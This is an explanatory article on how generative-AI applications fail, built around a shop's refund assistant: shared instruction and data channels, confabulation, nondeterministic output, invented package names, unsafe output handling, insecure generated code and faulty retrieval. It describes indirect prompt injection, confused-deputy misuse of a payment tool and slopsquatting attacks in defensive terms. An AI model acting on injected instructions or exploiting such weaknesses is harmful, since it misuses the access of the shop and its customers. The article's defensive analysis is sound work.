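# How generated content, retrieved context and autonomous workflows cause failures in AI applications

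## The parts of a generative-AI application and where failures enter

A generative-AI application is software that connects a generative model to prompts, data, other programs and users. The model produces new text, images or code. Most current applications use a large language model, which produces text. Examples include chat assistants and products that answer questions from a company's documents, write software or handle a customer's request from start to finish.

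Some failures in generative-AI applications, such as an expired password or a lost network connection, also occur in other software. Others come from the model and the way the application uses it. A failure mode is one specific way a system goes wrong, and a full description of it gives the cause, the path through the system and the effect. The path matters because the effect often appears far from the cause. For example, a program may pay the wrong amount because a search three steps earlier returned an outdated page.

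### One request on its way through the parts

Suppose an online shop runs a refund assistant built from the usual parts of a generative-AI application. The user, a customer, writes that a $60 kettle arrived cracked and asks for a refund.

The message first reaches the harness, an ordinary program that surrounds the model and runs the whole process. The harness holds the shop's standing instructions, for instance to refund damaged goods within 30 days of delivery. It passes the message to a retriever, which searches the shop's documents and returns the best-matching passages. This use of retrieved passages to produce an answer is called retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. The harness also loads the assistant's memory, which is information the assistant stored in an earlier session. It then joins the instructions, message, passages, memory and a description of each available tool into one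 long input. This input is the context, meaning all the text and other data the model receives when it produces an output.

The model uses the context to produce an output, which is either a reply to the customer or a tool call, a request that other software do something. Here the first output is a call to the order database. The model has no connection to the database, so the harness reads the call, checks its form and runs the query. The harness adds the result (delivery nine days ago) to the context, and the model uses the longer context to produce its next output, a call to the payment tool for $60. After the payment tool returns a confirmation, the model tells the customer that the money is on its way.

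An agent is a model that runs in a loop of this kind, choosing tool calls and receiving their results until it reaches a goal. An autonomous workflow is a task of several steps that one or more agents carry out without a person directing each step. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, a tutorial that also uses a refund agent as its example, write one turn of the loop as

S → Y → A → O → S′

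S is the state before the turn. It consists of the user's goal, the conversation, memory and retrieved material, the tools, and the condition of the outside world. Y is the model's output, A is the action the harness extracts from it, and O is the observation that comes back. O depends on both A and the condition of the outside world at that moment. The next turn starts from the updated state, S′.

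A failure can enter at any arrow. The harness may leave the relevant policy out of the context, or parse an output incorrectly and run the wrong action. The order database may be out of date. Anything added to the state by mistake remains there on the next turn.

The model is therefore only one possible source of failure. *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines an agent system as at least one generative model plus "scaffolding software", another name for the harness. *Trustworthy agents in practice*, from Anthropic, counts four parts (model, harness, tools and the environment in which they run) and warns that a badly configured harness or an overly permissive tool can cause failures even when the model is well trained. Anthropic sells the Claude models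 and so has an interest in that argument, but research on repairing agents supports it. According to *From Failed Trajectories to Reliable LLM Agents* (2026), failures often stem from how the harness presents information, enables actions and enforces policies, and not from the model's reasoning alone.

Faults can be hard to locate because a failure may appear in one part of an application and start in another. *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026), which draws its categories from failed agent runs, sorts failures by whether they appear in reasoning, control flow or action. It classes both wrong and missing context as reasoning failures. That describes the symptom fairly, but in the refund assistant the retriever might well be the part that needs fixing.

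### Instructions and data share one channel

Most software can keep commands separate from the data they work on. For example, a shop's database takes commands in a language called SQL. If a programmer pastes a visitor's text into a command, the visitor can write text that the database will execute. This attack is called SQL injection. Parameterised queries reliably prevent it by keeping the visitor's text separate from the command, so the database never treats the text as a command.

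Language models have no such fix, as David C explained in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025. A model receives a single sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and computes which token is likely to come next. The shop's rule "refund only damaged goods" and a customer's sentence "refund this order at once" both arrive as tokens in that sequence, and nothing in the standard mechanism forces the model to obey the rule and treat the customer's sentence only as data. Under the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools, tool descriptions also often enter the context as plain language, so an outside supplier's wording can change what the model does (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026, *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action*).

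Developers try to separate instructions from data by training models to prioritize instructions over anything in the data that resembles one, and by wrapping outside text in marker tags. David C objects that these measures add the distinction to a technology that doesn't have it built in. They make mix-ups less likely but do not rule them out. *ASIDE* (2025) tries changing the model itself, on the premise that ordinary fine-tuning of a standard architecture cannot enforce any separation. Every token enters a model as a list of numbers, and ASIDE rotates those lists for data, so the same word has a different numerical form in a document than in an instruction.

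Even a perfect separation of instructions from data would leave the refund assistant with a difficulty, because a customer's email contains both data about a cracked kettle and a legitimate request that the assistant should respond to. An assistant that ignored every request in customer text would be useless to the shop.

The shared channel allows indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions to the model in material that the application will read. In *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (2025), NIST treats this as the newest form of an old computer-security problem, the failure to separate trusted instructions from untrusted data. The material an application reads can also misdirect a reply without an attacker, for example when an old email quotes last year's refund rules.

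### Why the same input can give different outputs

At each step a language model computes a score z for every token in its vocabulary. A standard formula, the softmax, turns the scores into probabilities:

p(i) = exp(z(i)/T) / Σ(j) exp(z(j)/T)

The decoder then picks one token, usually by a weighted random draw, and the computation repeats with that token added. A high temperature, T, evens out the probabilities, and a low one concentrates them on the highest-scoring token.

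Hydari and Iqbal give a toy example in which the context is "refund order please" and the model chooses among four actions. At temperature T = 1, the probability is 0.637 for looking up the order, 0.202 for passing the case to a person, 0.142 for asking a question and 0.019 for refusing. Two runs of the same request would therefore begin with the same action only about 47% of the time. The numbers are artificial, and a real model generates an action as several tokens, but the sampling works the same way. A different token may change only the wording of a chat reply, but in an agent it can change the tool call, its result and the state from then on.

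Lowering T to 0.5 raises the probability of the lookup to 0.869. Outputs can still vary at a temperature of zero, even though the decoder always takes the top-scoring token. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines Lab, September 2025) reports that sending one question about the physicist Richard Feynman to a large open model 1,000 times at temperature zero produced 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses began with the same 102 tokens, then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" as the birthplace and 8 with "New York City".

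The cause was the server, which processes many users' requests in batches. The size of the batch changes the order in which the chip adds numbers, and because computers round as they add, the order affects the result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. When two tokens are almost equally likely, a rounding difference can decide between them. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found the effect significant for tokens with probabilities between 0.2 and 0.8 and negligible near 0 or 1.

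This source of variation can be removed, but the model then runs more slowly. Thinking Machines Lab got 1,000 identical answers by using routines whose results do not depend on batch size. In a speed test on a smaller model, an improved version of these routines took 42 seconds, compared with the usual 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of about 34% for its own serving software. Decoder settings cannot prevent variation that comes from outside the model, such as when the retriever finds a page that someone edited that morning or the order database times out. Repeatable answers can also still be wrong, although an error that recurs every time, such as a wrong refund, is easier to find.

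Ordinary programs also behave differently when their data changes, but a programmer can read their rules in the code and test the branches one by one. With a generative model, nobody can find a refund rule by reading its billions of parameters. Even a small rewording of a request creates a new case to test, and one successful run is weak evidence that the next will succeed. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework (2023) lists the practical results, including failure modes that are harder to predict, immature testing standards and difficulty deciding what to test.

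### Three versions of the refund assistant

The kettle request went through every part of the software, but a shop would more likely add the parts one at a time. Each addition creates a new trust boundary, a point where data or requests pass from a less trusted source to a more trusted part of the system.

| Version | What the assistant does | New trust boundary | What a failure can now reach |
|---|---|---|---|
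| A | Drafts replies, which an employee checks and sends | From the customer's message into the context | The wording of a draft |
| B | Also retrieves policy pages and customer emails | From the document store into the context | A draft that rests on somebody else's wrong or hostile text |
| C | Also issues refunds through a payment tool and keeps notes between sessions | From the model's output to the payment tool; from one session's notes into a later session's context | The shop's money, and decisions about later requests |

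In version A, the most likely failure is confabulation (also called hallucination), which is false content presented as true. The draft might promise a 60-day return period that the shop has never offered. Version A relies on the employee to catch such errors, which requires reading the draft carefully and knowing the policy.

Version B gives the model the actual policy, which should help. It also gives the model text written by people outside the conversation, such as a colleague who wrote a page two years ago or any stranger who has emailed the shop. The employee sees the draft but may never see the passages the model was given.

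Version C processes individual refunds without an employee. It keeps the boundaries of the smaller versions, and the combination is worse than any one of them, because a sentence in an old email that could only spoil a draft in version B can now trigger a payment. David C calls such a system an "inherently confusable deputy", a component that someone without its privileges can manipulate into using them. He passes on the design rule that while a model processes a party's text, it should have no more privileges than that party. Applied strictly, the rule would disable the payment tool whenever version C reads a customer's email, which is when the shop needs it. The shop therefore has to rely on limits and checks that do not depend on the model.

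### Accident and attack, output and action

Version C can lose money without an attack or a malfunction. Anthropic (2026), in its reply to NIST's request, describes a hypothetical user who tells an agent to delete all emails from the last month and all emails from a certain person. The agent deletes everything in either group, but the user meant only the emails in both. The agent stayed within its permissions and followed a possible reading of the words. In the shop, a customer who bought a kettle and then a lamp might write "refund my last order", meaning the kettle, and the assistant would refund the lamp. NIST's request also distinguishes attacks and planted backdoors from harm caused by the behaviour of uncompromised models.

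Accidental failures and attacks often enter an application the same way. An outdated policy page and a forged one reach the context through the same retriever and can cause the same wrong refund. But attacks can trigger a failure much more often. If an odd phrasing causes a wrong refund once in a thousand ordinary requests, the shop may accept the loss, but an attacker who discovers the phrasing will use it every time. The error rate in ordinary traffic is therefore a poor measure of safety under attack.

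There is more time to catch a failure that ends in an output than one that ends in an action. A person can correct a bad draft before sending it, but once a payment is made, the money has left the account. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) distinguishes the model's output from the agent's decision and the action itself, and access control from action control. In the shop example, access control determines which data the assistant may read, such as the customer's order history. Action control determines, at the moment of payment, whether the assistant may use the payment tool and whether this $60 should go to this customer.

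A risk profile lists risks and suggested actions for a class of technology, as NIST's Generative AI Profile (NIST AI 600-1) of July 2024 does for generative AI. A threat model analyses what can go wrong in one particular system, who could cause it, how it could happen and what the effect would be. Runtime evidence consists of measurements and traces from the system in operation. A trace is the ordered record of one run, including its inputs, retrieved passages, tool calls, results and approvals. In its request, NIST acknowledges that not every threat applies to every agent and asks how to assess a particular agent. The following sections cover each mechanism in turn, from generated output to memory, then compare them with NIST's profile, and finally cover a threat model for version C and the records of its runs.

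## Generated output that people and programs act on

Even in version A of the refund assistant, where an employee reads every draft, the output can do harm in two ways. Someone may believe a false draft, or a program may execute part of a draft's text, in which case the draft's accuracy hardly matters. Fixing one problem does little to prevent the other.

### Why models confabulate

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong. Their paper, *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, traces such answers to two stages of training.

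The first stage, pretraining, fits a model to a very large body of text. Kalai and colleagues argue that generating only true statements is at least as hard as telling true statements from false ones. Imagine a test made of plausible statements, half of them true and half of them false ones picked at random. The model accepts a statement if it gives that statement a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible false statements. Then

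err ≥ 2·err(iiv) − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err is the probability that the model generates a false statement, err(iiv) is the model's error rate on the "is it valid" test, |V| is the number of plausible true statements, and δ is a calibration error that should be small after pretraining.

If a birthday never appeared in the training text, a model that spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates will generate a wrong date 364 times in 365. On the test, it rejects every date, including the true one, so it gets half the items wrong. The formula gives 2 × 0.5 − 1/364, or about 0.997, which is almost exactly the real error rate. If 20% of birthdays appear exactly once in the training text, the theory predicts that the pretrained model will confabulate on at least 20% of birthdays.

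A small shop's return period is a similar kind of fact. A model trained on many return policies learns that 30 and 60 days are both common, but its training data may include this shop's policy only once or not at all.

A model that answered "I don't know" to everything would never be wrong, so confabulation is still not inevitable. The second stage, post-training, could teach a model when to say it doesn't know. But most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". The expected score of a guess is therefore its probability of being right, so guessing beats abstaining unless that probability is zero. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), training on preferences makes this worse when the reward favours confidence and length over accuracy.

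If the penalty for a wrong answer is c points, a guess with probability p of being right has an expected score of p − c(1 − p), which is positive only when p is above c/(1 + c). With c = 3, a model should answer only when it is more than 75% sure. Kalai and colleagues want to change how the main benchmarks are scored. They think a few extra tests for hallucination will not help much while the leaderboards that developers care about keep rewarding guesses.

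### A valid format is no evidence of truth

Programs need predictable input, so developers often make a model answer in JSON, a text format with named fields. Some serving software enforces the format by blocking every token that would break it. Suppose the shop's harness asks for the return period on an order and gets this:

`{"order": 4417, "return_period_days": 60}`

This is valid JSON with the right field names and a whole number where a number belongs. It would also pass a stricter rule that accepts only periods between 14 and 90 days, but the shop's actual period is 30 days. A strict format can even cause a false value, because the model has to supply some number if the harness requires one and has no way to record "unknown".

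Legal citations have a strict format too. In *Shahid v. Esaam* (2025), a divorce case before the Georgia Court of Appeals, a lawyer's brief cited "Johnson v. Johnson, 285 Ga. 408 (2009)" to support a claim for legal fees. The citation has the required volume, page and year, but the court could not find the case by name or number, and the rule it supposedly established contradicted more than 30 years of Georgia law.

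### Who relies on the false output

If the draft falsely promises 60 days, the employee can correct it in a minute. If the employee misses the error, a customer may keep the kettle for 50 days and then have a claim against the shop.

Jake Moffatt bought full-price Air Canada tickets to travel to a grandmother's funeral after the airline's support chatbot wrongly indicated that customers could claim a bereavement discount afterwards. A Canadian tribunal ordered a refund, as CBS News reported in *Air Canada chatbot costs airline discount it wrongly offered customer*. Air Canada argued that the correct information was elsewhere on its website. According to Business Law Today, the chatbot had even linked to the page that contradicted it, but that does not help a customer who trusts the answer and never opens the link. The conversation took place in 2022, so the chatbot may not have used a generative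 model, but a shop that uses one would be just as tempted to make the same defence.

In *Shahid v. Esaam*, a trial judge relied on two cases that do not exist in an order refusing to reopen a divorce. The husband's lawyer appeared to have drafted the order, and had cited the same two cases in an earlier filing. In the lawyer's appeal brief, 11 of the 15 citations were fictitious or irrelevant. The Georgia Court of Appeals vacated the order, sent the case back for a new hearing and fined the lawyer $2,500, the most it could. It suspected that the fake cases came from generative AI but made no finding about their origin.

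Similar cases have become common. The researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a database of court decisions about AI-invented material, mostly fake citations. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) reported 712 decisions as of late December 2025, about 90% of them written that year. The total had reached 1,398 by early May 2026 and 2,184 by October 10, according to Vaquill AI, a vendor that analysed the data. The database covers decisions in which a court discussed the problem, including some where AI use was only alleged. An error rate can't be calculated from these counts, because nobody knows how many AI-assisted filings were correct or how many fake citations went unnoticed.

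In most of the entries, a court caught the fake before ruling. In the worse ones, as in *Shahid*, the fake was caught only after a ruling. In May 2026 Georgia's Supreme Court vacated another trial court order, this one in a criminal case, and suspended a prosecutor from appearing before it for six months. In April a Quebec court annulled an arbitrator's award because it rested on authorities that did not exist. False text has also cost businesses and governments money. Paoli (2025) reported in *Fortune* that Deloitte's Australian firm agreed to refund part of the $290,000 price of a government report that cited non-existent research and included an invented quotation from a court judgment.

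All of these readers could have looked up the source, but software that acts on a false name usually can't. The best-studied example is package installation.

### Invented software packages

Programmers download packages, which are ready-made pieces of code, from public registries such as PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. The command `pip install` followed by a name fetches whatever PyPI holds under that name, and installing it can run its code immediately. If a model invents a package name, the command normally fails with an error and wastes a few minutes. But if someone has registered that name, the command installs their package, which could be malicious.

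*We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues, 2024), later published at the USENIX Security conference, measured how often models invent package names. The researchers had 16 models write 576,000 code samples in Python and JavaScript. About half of the prompts were popular questions from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, and a model wrote the rest from descriptions of popular packages. The researchers collected package names from install commands and by asking each model which packages its code needed and which the original task needed. They then compared every name with the registries' lists from January 10, 2024.

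Of 2.23 million package names, 440,445 (19.7%) were on neither list. Counting repeats only once, there were 205,474 invented names. On average, invented names made up 5.2% of the package names from the three commercial models, all from OpenAI's GPT series, and 21.7% of those from the open models. GPT-4 Turbo had the lowest rate, at 3.59%. Only 7% of the outputs contained install commands, so most of the names came from the follow-up questions. A programmer who never asks such a question would run into fewer invented names.

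Whether a model repeats an invented package name matters more to an attacker. Spracklen and colleagues took 500 prompts that had produced an invented package and ran each ten more times. The same name came back all ten times for 43% of the prompts and never came back for 39%.

An attacker can ask a model common programming questions, note which package names in its answers are missing from the registry, and upload malicious code under one of them. The attack succeeds when someone else asks a similar question, gets the same name and installs the package. Security researchers call this slopsquatting, and it requires no access to the victim or to the model's internals. In *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations*, Willison recounts that Bar Lanyado tried it with a harmless package called `huggingface-cli`, a name that models kept inventing, and counted 30,000 downloads in three months.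 Download counts include automated copying by mirrors and scanners, so probably far fewer people could have become victims.

The 2024 models are out of date. In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) gave the same prompts to five newer models in April 2026 and checked the names against the live registries in November.

| | Spracklen and colleagues, 2024 models | Churilov, 2026 models |
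|---|---|---|
| Models | 16 | 5 |
| Code samples or answers | 576,000 | 199,840 |
| Invented share of package names | 5.2% (commercial average), 21.7% (open average) | 3.63% to 5.02% |
| Overlap between models | 81% of invented names came from a single model | All five models invented the same 104 names |

The gap between open and commercial models has closed in this group, but the lowest rate of invented package names has barely changed. The comparison is only approximate, because Churilov took package names from install commands and import statements and did not ask the models follow-up questions. Three of the five models ran with little or no extended reasoning. The study did not cover agents that can look up a package before naming it, or small models that people run on their own computers. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026)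 found that one such small model, with 1.3 billion parameters, invented 39.2% of its package names across four languages.

An attacker who registers one of the 104 shared names could reach users of several companies' models. Churilov puts the cost of collecting such names at about $1,160, and neither registry reviews first-time uploads. Slopsquatting looks like a real attack, but one that has been little used so far. Within roughly six months, people had registered 25 of the 2,282 invented names (about 1%). At least one of those carried malware, and some of the others may belong to researchers or defenders. The models also still suggest at least 23 other names that had hosted malware before the registries removed it.

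### What checking and abstention can catch

The most direct way to catch a false statement is to compare it with an authoritative source. The shop's harness could extract the return period from each draft and compare it with the policy record. This works well for anything a program can match to a record, such as a price, a delivery date or an order number, but badly for a sentence like "the crack probably happened in transit".

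Checking that a cited case or software package exists is often not enough. Some of the cases in the *Shahid* brief were real but irrelevant to the point. A 2026 US court rule, quoted in UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), therefore requires verification that legal authorities in filings both "exist and are accurately cited". For packages, an existence check fails in the dangerous case, where an attacker has registered the invented name. *PackMonitor* (2026) proposes monitoring package names while the model is still generating them, but a check against an open registry has the same weakness at that stage. Checking against a list of reviewed packages would close the gap, though Spracklen and colleagues call such lists blunt and note that they need constant updating.

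The researchers also tried to stop models from inventing package names. Adding descriptions of real packages to the prompt lowered the rate of invented names from 16.1% to 12.2% for a DeepSeek model and from 26.3% to 13.4% for CodeLlama. Asking the models to check their own package names helped less, especially with CodeLlama, which tended to classify almost any name as valid. Further training on valid examples cut DeepSeek's rate to 2.7%, but the share of standard programming problems it solved fell from 51.4% to 25.3%.

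Abstention means the model declines to answer. In version A, it could leave the return period blank for the employee to fill in. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found that a moderate reward for "I don't know" during training reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models. However, in a 50-question test in *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026), two older OpenAI models told to abstain when unsure gave no unsupported answers but declined 10% of the questions they could have answered. In a shop, these unnecessary abstentions would create more work for employees.

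Abstention also depends on detecting uncertainty. A common method is to ask the same question several times and check whether the answers agree. This would catch the three different birthdays, but not the 43% of invented packages that appeared in all ten repeats.

### Output that another program executes

The second fault is passing a model's output to other components without enough validation or cleaning. OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security, describes it in *LLM05:2025 Improper Output Handling*, the fifth entry on its list of risks for language-model applications. OWASP treats this fault separately from overreliance, the broader habit of trusting a model's accuracy.

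Version A is enough for a harmless example. Suppose the employee reviews drafts in a web browser. Web pages are written in HTML, where the tag `<h1>` makes the browser display the text that follows as a large heading.

1. A customer writes that the shop's confirmation email contained the odd characters `<h1>Thank you</h1>` and asks whether the order went through.
2. The model drafts a correct reply, which confirms the order and explains that `<h1>Thank you</h1>` is a formatting error.
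3. The harness pastes the draft into the HTML of the review page.
4. The browser treats the tags as formatting. The employee sees "Thank you" in huge letters in the middle of the reply, and no tags.

The fault is in step 3. The model made no mistake, and every statement in the draft is true. But if the draft had contained a script, a small program that the browser runs, the script could have run in the employee's logged-in session and, for instance, sent replies in the employee's name. This is called cross-site scripting. The employee's review would not prevent it, because the script would run when the page opened, before the employee could read the draft.

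The remedy is to escape the draft by replacing each `<` with `&lt;`, which browsers display as an ordinary character. The harness has to do this when it inserts the draft into the page, because the same draft needs different treatment in a database or a command line.

| Where the output goes | How text becomes a command | Usual defence | What still gets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web page | The browser treats tags as formatting or scripts | Escaping | A false statement, neatly displayed |
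| Database query | A quotation mark ends the value, and the rest runs as SQL | Parameterised query | A well-formed wrong value, such as another customer's order number |
| Shell command | A character such as `;` starts a second command | Passing the arguments as a list, without a shell | The right program run on the wrong file |
| Program code | The whole output is a command | Sandbox | Flaws in code that people later use outside the sandbox |

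If the harness saves drafts by pasting them into SQL, even the apostrophe in "We're sorry" can break the query. A parameterised query prevents this by keeping the text separate from a fixed command. This doesn't help when the model writes the query itself, for example to answer an employee's question about last month's refunds, because there is no fixed command. The shop can limit the damage by giving the model a database account that can only read a few tables, but the query may still be wrong.

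A sandbox does something similar for code by running it in an isolated environment with restricted access to files and the network, so a program that tries to delete the shop's records can't reach them. But if a coding assistant installs a malicious package in a sandbox and adds it to the project's list of required packages, the next person to build the project will install it too, perhaps on a machine without those restrictions.

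Improper output handling is mostly an old software fault when the output goes to web pages, databases or shell commands. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre calls the results "classic security issues", and programmers have known about escaping and parameterised queries for decades. A team that already treats all text as untrusted needs few new tools for these cases.

Programmers used to be able to trust text that their own software produced. A model's output also comes from inside the application, but anyone whose words enter the context can influence it. Cleaning the customer's message on arrival is no longer enough either, because a model can produce a tag from a plain description of one, even if the message contained no `<`. A coding assistant's output is meant to be executed, so escaping it doesn't apply, and what matters is the quality of the code.

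### Vulnerabilities in generated code

Code that works correctly may still contain a vulnerability, a flaw that an attacker can exploit. For *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026) took 150 real vulnerabilities and removed the code around each one, first a function, then a file, then a larger part of the project. They had six AI models write the missing code from descriptions that didn't mention security. Hidden tests then checked whether the code worked and whether a known attack on it succeeded.

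The models' code worked in 73.6% to 91.3% of the 450 tasks, but it was both working and secure in only 16.4% to 25.1%. Claude Fable 5 had the highest combined score. Results were similar on SecureVibeBench, an older benchmark of 105 C and C++ tasks, where the best coding agent's code was correct and secure 23.8% of the time, according to *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026).

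In one attempt, the model Kimi-K3 wrote a program that worked but was insecure. The task was to import data files that users upload in an archive. Kimi-K3 tested its importer with 33 checks of its own, and the importer passed all 14 hidden functional tests. It failed all four security tests because it used a standard loading routine that creates whatever kinds of objects an uploaded file specifies. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol used the safe version of that routine and passed all the tests.

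These rates do not apply to ordinary code. Every task comes from code where programmers had already made a serious mistake, and Wu and colleagues deliberately favoured difficult cases. Some models also reproduced the original project's code from memory, including its flaw, which would happen less often in a new program. *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026) summarizes an analysis of 7,703 files in public repositories that were labelled as AI-written, which found a recognizable weakness in 12.1% of them. That sample is closer to everyday use, though a scan misses flaws that it has no pattern for. It is also less clear that people do better without AI. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) notes that user studies of programmers with AI assistants have reached partly conflicting results.

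An agent that reads a project before adding to it will usually match its style, and apparently also repeat its mistakes. In *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) gave agents identical tasks in two versions of the same project that differed only in the security of similar existing code. In 20 pairs of tasks from real C and C++ projects, the share of secure solutions was on average 35.4% lower when the similar code was insecure. The effect was much weaker in 96 tasks that asked for a new, independent web application, where insecure neighbouring applications lowered the share of correct and secure solutions by 3.4%.

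The simplest remedy is to ask for secure code. Wu and colleagues added one sentence to each task, asking for code free of plausible vulnerabilities, and reran four of the models. The share of solutions that both worked and were secure rose from 24.7% to 46.2% for GPT-5.6-Sol and by 16 to 17 points for two other models, but by only 1 point for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. A separate review also helps. When Sun and colleagues asked agents to look for bugs in their own vulnerable code, the agents identified the flaw 69.9% of the time. The test included only vulnerable code, so the figure doesn't show how often the agents would raise false alarms about sound code. A different model may be a better reviewer, since the six models in the benchmark together solved 44% of the tasks securely, far more than any one of them did alone.

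Reminders and reviews work best where the defence is a local check, such as making sure that data fits into the memory reserved for it. Without the reminder, the models secured about a third of the tasks of this type, but fewer than 1% of the tasks where the program had to withhold certain information. The reminder hardly helped with those tasks, which don't specify which data is private. If the shop wants a coding assistant to build its order page, somebody has to write down that customers may see only their own orders, and add a test in which one customer requests another's orders.

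## Retrieval that supplies the wrong context

Version B of the refund assistant searches the shop's documents before it drafts a reply. This should reduce confabulation, because the model can copy the return period from the policy page instead of generating a plausible one. But the draft depends on the passages the search returns, and these can be wrong even when no one is attacking the shop.

### How each step can fail

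Before a customer writes, the application splits the shop's documents into chunks, often a few hundred words each. *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (2025) describes several ways this can go wrong. Some chunks are fragmentary or ambiguous. Others are so large that they mix several topics, which lowers their search scores. Arbitrary cuts can also separate a definition from the text that relies on it. For example, if the shop's page is cut right after the sentence "These rules apply only to clearance items", the next chunk, "Customers have 14 days to return an item", looks like the general rule.

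An embedding model then turns each chunk into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. When a question arrives, the retriever converts it the same way and looks for the closest chunks. Closeness measures whether a passage is on the same topic as the question, so outdated passages usually count as close too. *Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) gives the example of a policy that changes from 30 days to 60. A question about the policy is almost equally close to both versions.

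The retriever ranks the chunks and keeps the best few, perhaps five. If the right one ranks sixth because the customer wrote "the spout snapped off" and the policy says "transit damage", the model receives a less relevant chunk instead. The harness then has to fit the chunks into the context and may cut off the sentence the model needs. *A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) calls this a packing failure, to distinguish it from a search that found nothing useful.

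Finally, the model may have the right passage and still answer wrongly. It may give a return period that was common in its training data, combine two rules incorrectly, or cite a passage that does not support the sentence. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), which draws on more than 150 papers, attributes 40.9% of RAG failures to retrieval and 30.9% to generation. Generation failures are hard to catch automatically. In one test, a common automatic measure flagged only 36.8% of 400 answers that experts had judged unfaithful to their passages.

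### Errors of retrieval and errors of use

A simple formula separates the two main sources of error:

P(correct) = r·u + (1 − r)·g

Here r is the chance that the needed passage is in the context, u is the chance of a correct answer with it, and g is the chance of a correct answer without it. Suppose version B has r = 0.9, u = 0.95 and g = 0.2. Then

P(correct) = 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.855 + 0.02 = 0.875

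Out of 1,000 drafts, 125 are incorrect. In 80 of them the passage was missing, and in the other 45 it was in the context but the model misused it. The shop can't tell these apart by reading the drafts, so it has to check the context for each one. Perfect retrieval would raise accuracy to 95%, while perfect use of the retrieved passages would raise it only to 92%, so the shop should probably work on its search first.

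In another 20 drafts, the model guessed correctly without the passage. These drafts look like successes, but the same guesses will be wrong once the shop changes its policy.

In practice, r and u often depend on each other, which the formula doesn't show. If the shop retrieves 20 passages per question, r might rise to 0.96, but the extra text could distract the model and lower u to 0.88. Accuracy would then fall to about 0.853. *A Systems-Level Analysis* reports experiments in which better retrieval did not always lead to better answers.

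### Sufficient context

In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) measured something close to u and g. They call a context sufficient if it contains enough information to support a plausible answer to the question. A page on how to pack a return is relevant to a question about the return period, but it is not sufficient.

People labelled 115 deliberately difficult pairs of questions and contexts, and judged the context sufficient in 54.8% of them. The researchers then recorded whether each model answered correctly, declined to answer or gave a wrong answer.

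| Model | Sufficient context: correct / declined / wrong | Insufficient context: correct / declined / wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 84.1% / 1.6% / 14.3% | 9.6% / 50.0% / 40.4% |
| GPT-4o | 82.5% / 4.8% / 12.7% | 23.1% / 61.5% / 15.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85.7% / 11.1% / 3.2% | 9.6% / 53.8% / 36.5% |
| Gemma 27B | 71.4% / 3.2% / 25.4% | 9.6% / 55.8% / 34.6% |

For Gemini 1.5 Pro, the formula with r = 0.548, u = 0.841 and g = 0.096 gives an accuracy of about 50%. However, g depends heavily on the questions. On HotpotQA, a set of questions based on Wikipedia, the same model was right 49.4% of the time with insufficient context. Some of those questions had only two possible answers, and the model could answer others from its training.

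Retrieval also made models less likely to decline. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined 84.1% of questions without retrieved text and 52% with it. Much of that drop is welcome, since retrieval is meant to make more questions answerable, but models also answer when the passages don't help. *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2025) reports that Gemma answered 10.2% of questions wrongly with no context and 66.1% wrongly with insufficient context. The second figure covers only questions with insufficient context, and those questions may have been harder.

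A program can estimate whether the context is sufficient before the model answers. Gemini 1.5 Pro, given one worked example, agreed with the human labels 93% of the time. A shop that refused to draft whenever the context was insufficient would lose the answers that models get right anyway. Joren and colleagues instead combined the sufficiency label with the model's own estimate of its confidence. This raised the share of correct answers among the questions answered by 2–10% for Gemini, GPT and Gemma. These models all date from 2024, and newer ones may be better at declining to answer.

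The definition of sufficient context does not require the context to be true. If the shop allowed 45 days last year and the search finds only last year's page, the context is sufficient but the answer is wrong. If the search also finds this year's page and nothing indicates which is current, the context is contradictory and therefore insufficient. A sufficiency check could catch the contradiction, but it would miss the error when the search finds only the outdated page.

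### Outdated and contradictory pages

*Stale-Document Poisoning* (Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger, 2026) collected 317 cases in medicine, law, software and platform policy in which official information had been reversed. It measured how often a model answered a question correctly on its own but wrongly after reading the outdated document. This happened with 30% of answers from a Llama model and 37% from a Qwen model. When the prompt told the models to follow the document, the rates rose to 66% and 75%.

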